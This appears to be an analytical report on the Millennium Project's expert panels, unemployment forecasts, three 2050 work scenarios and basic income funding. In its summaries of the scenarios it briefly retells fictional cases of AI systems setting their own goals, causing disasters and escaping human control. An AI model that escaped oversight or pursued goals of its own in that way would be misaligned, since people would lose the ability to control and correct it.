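About 30 of the 214 entries give only a place, with no employer or profession, so any count by occupation is rough. Only four affiliations mention AI, among them the Academy of Artificial Intelligence at Peking University and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. People known for AI research, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois, bring the total to about a dozen. Others at the listed technology companies and universities may well work on AI too, so a reasonable estimate is that 15 to 30 participants, or 7% to 14% of those named, worked mainly on AI.

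There were more futurists. About 30 people list an organisation devoted to futures studies or foresight, and many of the consultants probably do similar work.

The Millennium Project wanted politicians, international lawyers, diplomats and ethicists as well as AI experts, but the professions outside AI are harder to find on the panel. Two participants call themselves international lawyers. One works for Iceland's parliament, another is a former Chilean energy minister, and a few come from ministries or international organisations. South Asia Foresight mentions diplomats on the panel, but none of the listed affiliations is a foreign ministry or an embassy. Some of the participants who gave only a city, or who have retired, may be diplomats. Still, the panel seems to be drawn much more from the Millennium Project's own circle than from people who negotiate treaties.

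Some of the panelists came from The Millennium Project itself. The list includes Glenn and Gordon, 24 people named as Node Chairs or Co-chairs in the *Work/Technology 2050* report, and two others who give the Mexican Node as their affiliation. These 28 insiders make up 13% of the named panel. Some of the Chairs may have stepped down by 2023, but the count also leaves out anyone appointed after 2019. At least seven other participants worked alongside a current or former Chair, for example at 4CF in Poland or Prospektiker in Spain.

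These 28 people may be well qualified, but their presence is awkward because the organisation that wrote the proposals also helped to rate them. The ratings are anonymous, so outsiders cannot remove the insiders' answers. If all 28 rated a proposal 9 or 10 and exactly half of the other 186 respondents did, the published share would be 57% instead of 50%. Nothing suggests that the insiders voted as a bloc, but an effect of that size would be enough to reorder proposals with close scores.

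### The same people again

Several people had more than one part in the studies.

| Person | *Work/Technology 2050* | AGI Phase 1 | AGI Phase 2 | AGI Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerome Glenn | Wrote the report | On the team | Answered | Wrote a scenario |
| José Cordeiro | Adviser and Node Chair | On the team | Answered | Wrote a scenario |
| David Wood | Adviser | On the team | Not listed | Wrote a scenario |
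| Mariana Todorova | Node Chair | On the team | Not listed | Wrote a scenario |
| Ben Goertzel | No listed role | One of the 55 | Not listed | Wrote a scenario |
| Karl Schroeder | Adviser and Node Chair | One of the 55 | Answered | No role |
| Paul Werbos | Adviser | One of the 55 | Not listed | No role |
| Stuart Russell | No listed role | One of the 55 | Answered | No role |

Russell's involvement shows how one respected person can lend credibility to several products. He took part in Phases 1 and 2, supplied the warning on the front page of the Phase 2 report, and later joined the expert group that wrote for the UNCPGA. Yoshua Bengio and Jaan Tallinn, both among the 55, and Todorova also served in that group.

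Wood also ran a side survey in 2023, which drew on interim findings from Phase 1 and whose results were meant to feed back into the study. It was open to everyone who thought they had good insights to share, and Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* states that it was not an opinion poll. Cordeiro commented there too, as did Dirk Bruere, who later answered Phase 2.

It is sensible to keep inviting the same people, because they know the definitions and can build on earlier work. But when a Phase 2 result agrees with one from Phase 1, or a scenario uses an idea from both, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if it came from three unconnected groups.

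Only five of the 55 from Phase 1 seem to be on the Phase 2 list: Russell, Schroeder, Daniel Faggella, Gabriel Mukobi and probably Yudong Yang, whose name appears there without an employer. Altman, Musk and Hinton are not on it, so the Phase 2 ratings should not be read as the views of the famous names from Phase 1.

### Breadth or expertise?

The Millennium Project deliberately widened the panel beyond AI experts. It argues that trusted global governance also needs people who understand law, diplomacy, politics and ethics, and that governance will fail if "a small circle of experts and powerful states" designs it. Widening the panel makes sense, because machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of how an inspection treaty works or why states sign one, and many AI researchers work for companies that the rules would bind. AI specialists had also already contributed in Phase 1,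 when the team drew on their views to write the questionnaire.

The questionnaire mixed questions that call for different knowledge. Deciding whether several UN bodies should share the work of governing AGI mainly requires knowing those bodies. Most of the panel had little basis for an opinion on the technical question of whether software inside an AGI could audit it continuously without the AGI disabling it. The invitation pointed people with AI experience to the more technical questions, but it left participants to judge their own competence.

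Pooling the answers can then hide the specialists' view. Suppose 20 of 214 raters work on AI and all of them think a proposed safeguard is technically impossible, while 60% of the others give it a 9 or 10. The published result would be that 54% of raters gave it a 9 or 10, and the safeguard would look popular, with an ordinary level of disagreement.

It would be better to keep the panel broad and publish the ratings by profession than to narrow it to AI researchers, who would have their own blind spots. Daheim and Wintermann did something similar for the first work survey when they separated the estimates of people with more expertise, and the difference was informative. The Phase 2 report has no such breakdown. Participants answered a few demographic questions when they signed in, so the organisers may still have some of the data needed to produce one.

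## What did the first panel forecast about work?

The best-known result of the first work survey is a forecast that world unemployment could reach 24% by 2050. The panel's forecast for 2020 was much too high, even though a pandemic pushed unemployment to a record that year.

The Millennium Project team reviewed more than thirty studies on the future of work and, according to its *Work/Technology 2050* (2019), built a questionnaire from questions those studies had left out or answered poorly. Rejeski, Bezold and Glenn list ten questions in their launch slides for the report, *2015-16 State of the Future*. Participants gave numbers or ratings for some, such as how much unemployment to expect and which technologies would cause it, and answered others in their own words, such as what big changes might come by 2050. Daheim and Wintermann drew heavily on the more than 1,000 comments participants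 wrote, and the team later turned the results into scenarios.

### Unemployment to 2050

For the first question, participants estimated what percentage of the world "could be unemployed" if social, political and economic systems stayed the same while technology kept accelerating and globalisation continued. Extrapolations' *Unemployment Rates to 2050* reports 279 responses. The average estimates were 11% for 2020, 16% for 2030, 20% for 2040 and 24% for 2050. The actual rate at the time was about 6%.

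Nearly everyone expected unemployment to rise, but they disagreed about how much. Some expected 50% by 2050, or even "nearly total unemployment". Participants with more forecasting experience gave an average of 27% for 2050, and those with less gave an average of 21%. Daheim and Wintermann report averages but not medians, so a few very high answers may have raised the overall average of 24%. For example, the average would be 24% if 250 people had said 20% and the other 29 had said 60%.

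The wording also makes the answers hard to interpret. Participants had to think of unemployment in terms of "being employed today", so someone who expected freelancing or self-chosen projects to replace salaried jobs could give a high number and still welcome the change. One participant wrote that the present idea of unemployment would have disappeared by then. The 24% probably combines answers from people who feared mass poverty and people who looked forward to the end of wage labour.

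The publicity gave higher unemployment figures than the panel's average. Rejeski and colleagues presented 25–50% unemployment by 2050 as the "business-as-usual forecast", a range that starts just above that average. IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, repeated the range. The pre-publication draft of The Millennium Project's *Work/Technology 2050* (2019) gives only the upper figure, about twice the panel's average. According to the draft, a "growing body" of AI experts believes that half the world could be unemployed by 2050, under the same conditions as in the survey question.

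### What destroys jobs and what creates them

Participants rated the impact of various factors from 0 (none) to 10 (very marked).

| Factor | Expected effect | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | Unemployment | 7.51 |
| Technologies converging and reinforcing one another | Unemployment | 6.92 |
| Artificial intelligence | Unemployment | 6.81 |
| Education and training falling behind technology | Unemployment | 6.43 |
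| 3D and 4D printing | Unemployment | 6.14 |
| Drones | Unemployment | 5.35 |
| Nanotechnology | Unemployment | 5.19 |
| Synthetic biology | Unemployment | 4.66 |
| New economic concepts and concepts of work | More jobs than it replaces | 7.17 |
| Self-employment, freelancing and support for them | More jobs than it replaces | 7.07 |
| Growth in leisure, recreation and healthcare | More jobs than it replaces | 6.67 |

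These ratings measure impact on a scale, not the number of jobs, so they don't show whether the panel expected a net loss of jobs. Most of the expected causes of unemployment are technologies, while two of the three expected sources of new jobs are ways of organising work. Daheim and Wintermann give platforms and the sharing economy as examples of new economic concepts, but these may divide existing work among more people without adding much to it.

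Synthetic biology may have come last because few participants knew much about it. Rejeski and colleagues noted "little understanding" of its future and its effects on work.

### Would new work replace the old?

Participants who expected lasting unemployment argued that people would be unable to catch up this time. After the Industrial Revolution, workers displaced by one machine could move to tasks that no machine could do. Once an AI can see and can learn how to learn, it may also take over new tasks soon after they appear. One participant described AI as a second intelligent species that would be far more capable than people and far cheaper to employ.

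Glenn and Florescu, in *2015-16 State of the Future*, leaned towards this side. They expected AI that could write software and deploy it around the world simultaneously, and noted that investing in technology usually paid better than investing in labour. They conceded that technology might still create more jobs than it eliminated, as it had before, but thought long-term unemployment "very plausible" because change was now so much faster.

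Those who expected new work to replace old could point to the industrial and information ages, which, the questionnaire noted, had both created more jobs than they replaced. Participants also saw new machines creating work. According to one comment, most 3D printing shops already employed more people to rework customers' confused designs than to tend the printers, and homes with several robots would need somebody to repair them. The launch slides said that self-employed people could look for customers worldwide instead of for local jobs that didn't exist.

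The technology experts whom Pew Research Center canvassed about the following decade were divided too. Pew's *Key Findings* reports that the optimists also argued that technology had historically created more jobs than it destroyed.

The historical argument is better than the examples. Software can learn tasks like reworking a confused design, so such work may provide jobs only until the software improves. But history is an uncertain guide, because past machines could do only some of what people do. The argument for lasting unemployment is uncertain too, because it assumes that AI will become both very capable and cheap before 2050. Some participants doubted this and thought that self-learning AI would appear only at the end of the period or later. Much of the dispute about jobs therefore came from disagreement about AI. One survey question was about what people would have to resolve to settle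 the matter, and the first item on the slide of answers was how intelligent AI can become.

Some participants took positions in between. One thought AI would create work but perhaps fewer jobs, and another expected unemployment to rise first in industrialised countries while developing countries gained jobs. The majority expected automation to reach one profession after another over a transition of ten to twenty years, which would end between 2025 and 2035 counting from 2015, and then a completely new economic system.

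### Basic income, education and taxes

The survey asked how necessary "some form of guaranteed income" would be by 2050. Thirty percent of those who chose an answer called it absolutely necessary and 29% very important. Another 20% thought it could help, 15% found it irrelevant and 6% thought it unnecessary. AAI Foresight's *Signals* (2015), like other summaries, reported the first two groups together as 59%.

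That figure depends on who is counted. The votes on the launch slide add up to 182, but the slide reports 212 responses. The published percentages match the total of 182. If the other 30 people commented without choosing an option, the first two groups made up only 50% of those who responded. In May 2015, when the survey had just over 200 participants, The Millennium Project's *The Nature of Work will Change or the World Faces Massive Unemployment* (2015) put the two groups' share at "nearly half". Opinion may have shifted as more people joined, or the organisers may have changed how they counted.

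Daheim and Wintermann were wrong to describe the result as 60% of experts favouring an unconditional basic income. The question didn't specify an unconditional income, and a participant could think the income necessary without favouring it. The launch slides include the possibility of requiring some public work in return.

Participants disagreed sharply about basic income. One argued that a guaranteed minimum leads to better education and less crime, and another that it would slow growth and worsen poverty. The survey couldn't settle this, partly because, as Rejeski and colleagues acknowledged, nobody had produced plausible projections of what a basic income would cost and how governments would pay for it. They listed possible funding sources, including taxes on robots, carbon and international financial transfers, and a global minimum corporate tax. They also hoped that automation would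 lower the cost of living and so make a basic income cheaper to provide. By May 2015, nearly twice as many participants expected living costs to fall by 2050 as did not.

The panel didn't vote on most of these taxes separately, but it rated twelve broader actions on how likely they were to happen and how effective they would be, where 5 meant that the action would solve the problem. The table shows six of these actions.

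| Action | Effectiveness (1–5) | Probability (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain people for more sophisticated skills | 3.43 | 3.20 |
| Offer incentives to create and attract highly skilled jobs | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Replace state social systems with a basic income system | 3.20 | 2.48 |
| Tax the wealth from new technologies to support the community | 3.04 | 2.74 |
| Teach self-employment and entrepreneurship widely | 3.03 | 2.56 |
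| Invest public money in technology companies and use the profits to support the unemployed | 2.87 | 2.40 |

The panel thought no action would come close to solving the problem, and its ratings of the actions differed less on effectiveness than on probability. Participants thought a basic income would work about as well as incentives for skilled jobs but was much less likely to happen. They also doubted that the money would be available. On a separate scale of 0 to 10, they rated the probability of new tax programmes that begin to close the income gap at about 4.7. They considered very uneven development the most likely outcome, at 8.05, with successful policies in some parts of the world and none in others.

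Participants on both sides of the dispute about jobs supported education. They wanted schools to stop preparing people for one profession and help them build a range of skills, including basic programming and the ability to teach themselves. But if AI learns new tasks faster than people can, retraining only delays the loss of work. The participant who compared AI to a second species concluded that education too would eventually become irrelevant.

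### The estimates against the record

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, estimates the world's unemployment rate each year. It counts people as unemployed if they have no job, are looking for one and could start soon. Our World in Data's *Unemployment rate* (2025) warns that the figures from 2020 onwards are quite uncertain, but the panel's estimates are too far from those figures for the uncertainty to matter much.

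| Year | Panel's average | ILO rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11% | 6.6% |
| 2025 | 13.5%, if the rise was steady | 4.9% |
| 2030 | 16% | Not yet known; about 4.9% expected until 2027 |
| 2040 | 20% | Not yet known |
| 2050 | 24% | Not yet known |

Global unemployment reached a record 6.6% in 2020, according to AméricaEconomía's *ILO estimates global unemployment rate of 4.9% in 2024* (2024). This makes the panel's forecast look better than it otherwise would, because the rate rose that year for reasons unrelated to automation. It had been 5.4% the year before, according to Business Standard's *No recovery in global jobs market from pandemic until at least 2023* (2021). The participants with more expertise in AI and technology had expected 14%, so they missed by the most. Their expertise was no reason to believe the higher estimates for 2020, although Daheim and Wintermann's emphasis on how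 people who knew more gave higher estimates could easily be read that way.

By 2025 the unemployment rate was 4.9%, which the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* describes as historically low. The same launch slides included a more accurate forecast than the panel's, from the Millennium Project's State of the Future Index, which combines 28 measures of how the world is doing. Its ten-year projection for 2025 was 6.2%, or 1.3 percentage points too high. A steady rise between the panel's estimates for 2020 and 2030 would have put the 2025 rate at 13.5%, or 8.6 points too high.

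The estimate of 16% unemployment by 2030 now looks very unlikely. Daily Sabah's *Global unemployment to hold steady, but decent jobs lacking* (2026) reports that the ILO expects the rate to stay about the same until 2027, with 186 million people out of work in 2026. A rate of 16% would mean about 600 million unemployed by 2030.

Unemployment is below the level the panel expected for 2020, even on a broader measure than the official rate. The official rate could miss much of the problem, because more than half of the world's workers have informal jobs, without contracts or protection, and many who lose better work may end up in those jobs instead of being counted as unemployed. The ILO's broader "jobs gap" also counts people who want work but aren't actively looking for it. *Employment and Social Trends 2026* (2026) puts this gap at 408 million people, roughly 10% of everyone who has a job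 or wants one, which is still below the panel's forecast. The conditions in the survey question don't excuse the forecast, because economic systems changed little between 2015 and 2020.

The error is good evidence that the panel expected the effects of automation too soon. The panel had forecast a steady rise in unemployment, which had not begun ten years later. If unemployment does reach 24% in 2050, it will have stayed flat for a long time and then risen steeply.

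A failed forecast for 2020 can't rule that path out, because the outcome in 2050 depends on what AI can do by then and how societies respond. A correct figure in 2050 wouldn't prove the panel's reasoning right, since a war or another pandemic could produce it, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The participants who doubted that self-learning AI would arrive before the end of the period have so far been right about unemployment for the wrong reason. AI has advanced much faster than they expected, but world unemployment has not risen.

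### AI and employment in 2026

The first effects may be visible among young people. Global Issues' *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again* (2026) summarises an August ILO report that found unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 reached 12.4% in 2025, after a two-decade low in 2023. Some of the worst increases were in rich countries. In North America the rate rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 9.8% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Le chômage des jeunes progresse dans le monde (OIT)* (2026).

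The ILO estimates that 6.1% of the jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 are in occupations highly exposed to AI. Many are clerical and administrative jobs, whose number has fallen since 2023. The decline fits the panel's expectation that automation would spread to white-collar work, though the panel rated robotics as a bigger threat than AI. The timing alone doesn't show that AI caused it, and the ILO also blames slow growth, weak job creation and geopolitical tensions for the rise in youth unemployment.

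The global unemployment rate would be slow to change even if AI were the main cause of such an effect. Young office workers in rich countries are a small part of the global workforce, and most employment growth is in poorer countries (Lennon, 2026, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*). In rich countries, ageing is shrinking the working-age population, which can hold unemployment down even when employers create few jobs.

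## What happens in the three scenarios of work in 2050?

The three scenarios share a workforce of 6 billion people and nearly the same technology, including AGI in the 2030s. They differ mainly in how well governments and AI developers prepare for it. About 17% of the workforce is unemployed or between kinds of work in the first scenario, and 33% in the second. The panel's average estimate of 24% unemployment falls between the two.

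### How Glenn wrote them

According to The Millennium Project (2019), Jerome Glenn wrote all three scenarios, drawing on the answers to the first survey. Panels then reviewed the drafts. Zugasti's slides, *Future of Work & Technology 2050*, list a separate real-time Delphi for each scenario. The revised versions went to the Nodes for the national workshops.

It is unclear what the reviewers changed. The report's introduction gives no example of a revision they prompted, and the earliest version in circulation, The Millennium Project's *Three Alternative Scenarios of Work/Technology 2050* (2016), dates from after the review.

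Glenn kept editing the scenarios after that. Between the 2016 version and The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018), the number of people killed by bioterrorists in the first scenario rose from over 2 million to at least 25 million. In the third, the share of basic income funded by taxing robots rose from 10% to 11%, which made the funding sources add up to 100% instead of 99%. The plots and the labour-force figures stayed the same.

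The third scenario's closing reflections repeat, almost word for word, a passage from the abstract of *The world in 2050*, an article about an earlier normative scenario by the Millennium Project. A normative scenario starts from a future people want and works out how they could reach it. *2050 Global Normative Scenarios* (1999) presented the earlier scenario some 15 years before the work survey, so the third scenario's happy ending can't have come from the survey's panel.

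### It's Complicated – A Mixed Bag

The first scenario continues existing trends. A severe recession in 2021 makes people rethink economics, and investors spend the $7–10 trillion that had sat idle since the 2008 financial crisis. Much of it goes into synthetic biology, the design of new organisms, and the field becomes a major employer.

Elsewhere the economy grows without adding many jobs. Labour unions respond by setting up databases where employers list the jobs they expect to offer over the next several years. Union members whose jobs are about to disappear get first choice of retraining. This works until the mid-2030s, when AGI can learn almost anything much faster than people can. Unemployment rises again, and governments come under pressure to guarantee incomes.

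Most of the countries that make these payments could not have afforded them earlier. But by the mid-2030s, technology has made health care, energy and construction cheaper, and new taxes on robots, AI, carbon and financial transfers raise money. The payments cover only what people need to survive, so people still look for other income. Some countries have to cut the payments during recessions, and migrants move to wherever the payments are safest.

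By 2050, 2 billion people have an employer, 2 billion work for themselves, 1 billion work in the informal economy, and 1 billion are unemployed or in transition. Unemployment is high where governments made no long-range plans, and some corporations have grown beyond government control. AI characters from computer games start to set their own goals around 2040 and cause several disasters before volunteer hackers stop them.

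Glenn gives two reasons why so many people still have work. Unions and some entrepreneurs push for machines that assist workers instead of replacing them, and automation is limited because unemployed people can't buy much of what the machines produce. The second reason is weak because low demand may slow automation, but it also reduces the need for workers. In the second scenario, Glenn uses the same mechanism to explain why the economy gets worse.

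### Political/Economic Turmoil – Future Despair

In the second scenario, political leaders spend the 2020s on short-term quarrels while lobbyists protect immediate profits. When one government does draw up a strategy, the next ignores it.

The economic decline starts when robots and 3D printers let countries make goods locally, so cheap labour in Asia and Africa loses its advantage from the late 2020s. Export income falls and unemployment rises. People then buy less, which weakens the economy further and leaves governments short of money for pensions and health care. Governments also have no guaranteed income system in place. Crime spreads, companies hire mercenaries, and many countries welcome martial law.

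Two acts of violence make recovery harder. Autonomous weapons massacre thousands of unemployed demonstrators in six cities at once. This turns many people against technology, and anti-science politicians take power in some major countries. In 2035, a lone extremist from the anti-technology movement kills over 125 million people with a synthetic-biology weapon.

So many developers compete to build AGI that few safeguards are in place when it appears in the 2030s. Some systems develop their own goals and escape human control. By 2050 nobody understands what they are doing, and a new religion has formed to explain it. Only 1 billion people are employed, another 1 billion are self-employed, 2 billion work in the informal economy, and 2 billion are unemployed or in transition. The one hopeful sign is a rumour that leaders are planning a new kind of government that would combine AGI with a TransInstitution.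 The Millennium Project uses this term for a body run jointly by governments, companies, universities, NGOs and international organisations.

The part about trade is the best argued, because each step is a reason for the next. The attack of 2035 has much less to do with unemployment, since bioterrorists also kill millions in the first scenario, where governments cope fairly well.

### If Humans Were Free – The Self-Actualizing Economy

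In the third scenario, governments study how to handle mass unemployment before they know whether it will come. Experiments with basic income go well, but in 2025 the US Congress fails to pass a 35% flat tax to fund it.

In the mid-2020s the public also begins to fear that superintelligence will soon follow AGI. A campaign to stop AGI research fails but pushes developers to cooperate. They build an AGI whose superintelligent successor works well with people. By 2050 humanity depends on a system it doesn't fully understand, which Glenn compares to depending on gravity.

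The economic turning point again comes in the mid-2030s. AGI coordinates thousands of narrower systems that run transport, farms and cities. The cost of living falls, and basic income becomes affordable. Congress passes its own version of basic income in the early 2030s. Truck drivers buy robot trucks and manage them through an online exchange, which leaves them time for other work. Personal AI "avatars" search overnight for interesting and sometimes paid activities. Artists and advertisers encourage people to work for themselves.

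The result is what Glenn calls the self-actualization economy, in which people work to develop their abilities and give their lives meaning because they no longer need a job to live. Zugasti relates it to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. People can concentrate on fulfilling their potential once technology and basic income meet their material needs. In 2050, 3 billion people are self-employed, 1 billion have an employer, 1 billion remain in the informal economy, and the last billion are "in transition to self-employment".

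Three billion self-employed people would need many customers, and an AI that can do most jobs can also do much freelance work. Glenn doesn't estimate how much the self-employed would earn. If most earn very little, this economy is closer to one in which billions of people live on basic income and spend their time on hobbies.

### What separates the three

| | Mixed Bag | Turmoil | Self-Actualizing Economy |
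|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Self-employed | 2 billion | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Informal economy | 1 billion | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Unemployed or in transition | 1 billion | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Governments | Some plan ahead | Gridlock and no lasting strategy | Plan early for AGI and basic income |
| AGI | Makes much retraining useless | Escapes human control | Lowers the cost of living and leads to a friendly superintelligence |
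| Income without a job | Basic income in some countries | No guarantee | Basic income for nearly everyone |
| Turning point | AGI outpaces retraining in the mid-2030s | Low-wage countries lose their exports around 2030 | Basic income becomes affordable in the mid-2030s |

The labour-force figures are assumptions, and Zugasti's slide presents them under the heading "Global Employment Assumptions". Glenn chose the numbers to fit the stories, so they are not evidence of how many jobs would survive.

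The first and third scenarios are also more alike than their titles suggest. In both, 4 billion people are employed or self-employed, 1 billion work informally and 1 billion have no settled work. The only difference in the numbers is that a billion more people work for themselves instead of an employer in the third scenario. The two scenarios otherwise differ in how content people are and how secure their income is.

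About 3 billion people had work in the early 21st century. In the first and third scenarios, 4 billion are employed or self-employed in 2050, so Glenn concludes that technology created at least as much work as it replaced. He concludes that it did not in the second scenario, where only 2 billion have work.

The comparison is unfair to the second scenario. The 3 billion must include informal workers, who made up more than half of the world's workers, but Glenn leaves them out of the totals for 2050. If they are included, 4 billion people work in the second scenario, which is also more than 3 billion. The informal jobs may be bad, but that is a separate objection. A larger workforce could also explain the increase, even if technology contributed nothing.

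The total of 6 billion is high. The ILO's figures imply a workforce of about 3.8 billion in 2026, so the workforce would have to grow by more than half in 24 years. That might be possible if hardly anyone retires, as in the first scenario.

The scenarios differ mainly in three assumptions: whether governments plan before AGI arrives, whether its developers cooperate on safety, and whether people who lose their jobs have another way to support themselves. Because all three change together, a reader can't tell which matters most. A country might do well with cooperative AI developers but no basic income, or badly with a basic income but uncooperative developers, and the scenarios include neither case.

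The International Science and Technology Organization, an online system that shares knowledge about new technologies and their risks, appears in all three scenarios. It works tolerably in the first and well in the third. In the second, it has the support of the UN Security Council, which can stop dangerous research, but it becomes a site of cyberwarfare and nobody trusts it. Glenn calls the system well structured even there and offers little explanation of why its defences fail only in that scenario, which is what anyone designing such a body would most need to know.

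### Could the third scenario pay for its basic income?

Basic income holds the third scenario together, and Glenn describes its funding in unusual detail. In the 2019 draft from The Millennium Project, the new costs are met as follows, on average across the countries that report data:

| Source | Share of new costs |
|---|---|
| Reducing tax havens | 20% |
| Value-added tax | 12% |
| Taxes on carbon and other pollution | 11% |
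| Tax on wealth from new technologies | 11% |
| Licences and taxes on robots | 11% |
| Leases and taxes on national resources | 10% |
| Tax on international financial transfers | 9% |
| Minimum corporate tax | 9% |
| State-owned shares in companies | 7% |

The argument is most careful in the 2025 congressional debate over the plan. Opponents point out that paying $20,000 a year to each of 345 million Americans would cost about as much as the federal budget. Glenn puts the cost at $6.7 trillion, though these figures multiply to $6.9 trillion. Supporters reply that children would get only a quarter of the adult payment, so a family of four would receive $50,000 instead of $80,000.

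Half of that family's members are children, so the example overstates the saving. If a fifth of Americans were children, the total would fall only from $6.9 trillion to about $5.9 trillion. The bill fails in the story, which is realistic.

The plan succeeds later because living becomes cheaper. A payment of $10,000, the upper limit Glenn gives for average basic needs worldwide in 2050, would halve the original American cost to about $3.5 trillion. Glenn offers many reasons for the lower prices, from automated farming to buildings that produce their own energy, but doesn't estimate how much any of them would save. Some are doubtful, such as cheap energy from low-energy nuclear reactions, better known as cold fusion, which nobody has reliably shown to work. He also leaves out the price of land, which cheaper construction wouldn't necessarily lower.

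The funding shares are harder to defend, because they are percentages of an unstated total. Paying $10,000 a year to everyone in the workforce of 6 billion would cost $60 trillion a year. If savings on existing welfare and other adjustments halved the new cost, tax havens would have to supply $6 trillion every year. Glenn expects $18 trillion to return from them, but this is a stock of wealth rather than an annual income, so it would last only three years even if governments confiscated all of it.

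Carbon taxes have a similar problem. Carbon and other pollution taxes provide 11% of the money, yet a few paragraphs later Glenn writes that carbon taxes now raise almost nothing because clean energy has succeeded. He suggests that income tax from the growing number of self-employed people will help, but they would have to earn well. Taxing robots could also slow the automation that is supposed to lower the cost of living.

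Glenn's evidence that people would use the money well comes from basic income experiments. Real trials can show how recipients behave, but a small trial with outside funding can't show what happens when a whole country has to raise the taxes to pay for it. Some of the evidence is also part of the fictional scenario, since the June 2016 draft reported good results from Finland, whose national trial didn't begin until January 2017.

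The Millennium Project reports that a later panel rated an action listing many of the same taxes 6.65 out of 10 for effectiveness and 6.02 for feasibility. Another of the 93 actions was to produce cash-flow projections to find out whether, when and where a basic income would be sustainable. These projections had yet to be made, whereas in the scenario governments had already done them and found that a basic income would be sustainable in the mid-2030s.

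### The third scenario in the AGI book

Glenn's 2025 book on AGI governance reprints the third scenario as one of its four parts, with a new subtitle, "a 2050 Scenario Made Possible by AGI". The scenario comes after the views of the 55 contributors and the Phase 2 results. The book does not include the other two scenarios.

The two lines of research join here, with the work study supplying a future worth having and the AGI study supplying rules that might make it possible. Glenn had some basis for the subtitle, because AGI was in the story from the start and helped to make basic income affordable. But in the original, synthetic biology, new taxes, early planning and a change of culture also contributed to the good outcome. A reader who sees only this scenario, under this subtitle, could easily conclude that well-governed AGI normally leads to a good outcome, whereas the full set of scenarios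 shows people struggling even when governments do some things right.

The scenario is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the book, much of which is about a UN agency and national licensing. In the 2019 version, developers and the International Science and Technology Organization cooperate so successfully that the world avoids government and international regulation, which Glenn says would have been too slow. He may have changed his mind as AGI came closer, but if so, the old scenario can't illustrate what the new rules would achieve.

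After discussions with Glenn, Moritz von Stetten of the German Node has since reread the work scenarios with AGI in mind. According to the Millennium Project's *Anticipating AGI and the Future of Work* (2026), the resulting paper concludes that AGI could enable a self-actualising economy, but only with early and effective regulation. This reverses one of the scenario's assumptions and brings it into line with the AGI study.

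Glenn has also moved the date from 2050 to 2040, reusing much of the text in a November 2023 essay, Imagining the Digital Future's *Augmented intelligence can inspire humanity to significantly upgrade everything*. Basic income still becomes affordable only in the mid-2030s, so the transition has about five years to get well under way instead of fifteen. The essay opens with the word "Ideally", a useful warning that the original scenario lacks.

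### Why there are no probabilities

The Millennium Project was more interested in what people should do about automation than in how many would be unemployed by a given year, so its scenarios needed to be plausible enough to discuss, and their probability mattered less. A probability would also mean little for stories this detailed. If a story depended on ten independent events, each 80% likely, the chance of all ten happening would be only 11%.

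Leaving out probabilities lets people in a workshop discuss what their country would do if its exports collapsed without first agreeing on how likely that is. They can also look for actions that would help in all three scenarios, such as better protection against engineered diseases.

A finance ministry with limited money, deciding between retraining and a basic income fund, needs some idea of whether AGI will make retraining useless, and how soon. It can't work out how to divide the budget from three scenarios of equal standing. Vivid details may also make a scenario feel more likely, although each added detail makes it less likely.

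Readers will probably assign their own probabilities to the scenarios, and the labels make this more likely. The Millennium Project calls the first scenario a "business-as-usual" projection, which sounds like a forecast. The launch slides for the first survey had used the same phrase for unemployment much higher than the scenario's 17%.

The scenarios' dated events can be wrong even though they have no probabilities attached. In the second scenario, world unemployment passes 15–20% in the early 2020s, when the real rate peaked at 6.6%. The scenarios may also be too late in placing AGI that rewrites its own code in the 2030s, mostly around the middle of the decade. In May 2026, Glenn thought such systems possible between 2028 and 2031. If he is right, governments have several years less to prepare than in the third scenario, and the lower prices that were meant to make a basic income affordable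 may not arrive any sooner.

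## Which actions did the workshops propose, and how were they rated?

The second half of *Work/Technology 2050* proposes actions. Participants in about 30 workshops discussed the scenarios and made more than 250 suggestions. The Millennium Project's staff condensed these into 93 actions, and five panels rated them. The panels rated most actions moderately well. The highest-rated actions, such as teaching creativity or setting up a government agency to forecast technology, had more to do with education and foresight than directly with jobs.

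### The workshops

Cornelia Daheim, chair of the German Node, encouraged Glenn to follow the scenarios with workshops. By October 2015 this was the official plan. In The Millennium Project's *Global scenarios and national workshops to address future work technology dynamics* (2015), Glenn promised to give the scenarios to countries around the world so they could develop their own long-term strategies. Node Chairs organised the workshops, which generally had one discussion group for each of five fields: government, business and labour, science and technology, education, and culture.

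The Millennium Project's press release *STEM Education is Not Enough to Address the Future of Work* is the source of the usual description, 30 workshops in 29 countries, but the number of countries is almost certainly wrong. The Millennium Project gives both 29 and 20 on its web page for the report, and its 2019 draft lists only 19 countries, plus a European network of futurists. Eleven of those countries held more than one workshop, but if there had been 30 workshops in 29 countries, only one country could have done so. The 29 may include countries where workshops were only planned. A slide by Zugasti has 20 entries for workshops already held (the 19 countries and the European network) and nine countries where workshops were still being planned.

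Nine of the 19 countries are in Europe and six are in Latin America. South Africa was the only African country, and South Korea and Israel were the only Asian ones. The second scenario begins with low-wage countries in Asia and Africa losing their exports, so the people with the most reason to worry about it were largely absent from the workshops.

### A workshop in Berlin

One of a series of workshops in Germany took place on 15 July 2017 at a futures conference at the Free University of Berlin. Daheim and Schoon (2017) reported the results in *The Future of Work 2050*. Daheim presented the scenarios, then students on the university's master's course in futures studies led the working groups.

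The list of participants has 32 names, including seven student facilitators. The others include five foresight consultants, three people from the Deutsches Theater (one of them a director), a Commerzbank manager, a Deutsche Welle journalist and a crisis manager. Nobody on the list gave a ministry, political party or trade union as an affiliation. The list may be incomplete, because Daheim and Schoon describe eight groups of six to eight people, which would require at least 48 participants unless some people sat in more than one group.

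The groups worked on politics, the economy, science, education and society. They used only the second and third scenarios, the two extremes. They had three main questions:

- What must happen for each scenario to come true?
- What do the people and institutions involved need to do to bring it about or stop it?
- Which events could occur along the way?

The organisers asked for actions only in the second question and mainly wanted the groups to develop plausible images of future work, so many of the results are forecasts. Participants expected freelancing to become a basic way of organising work and thought institutional education might be obsolete by about 2040.

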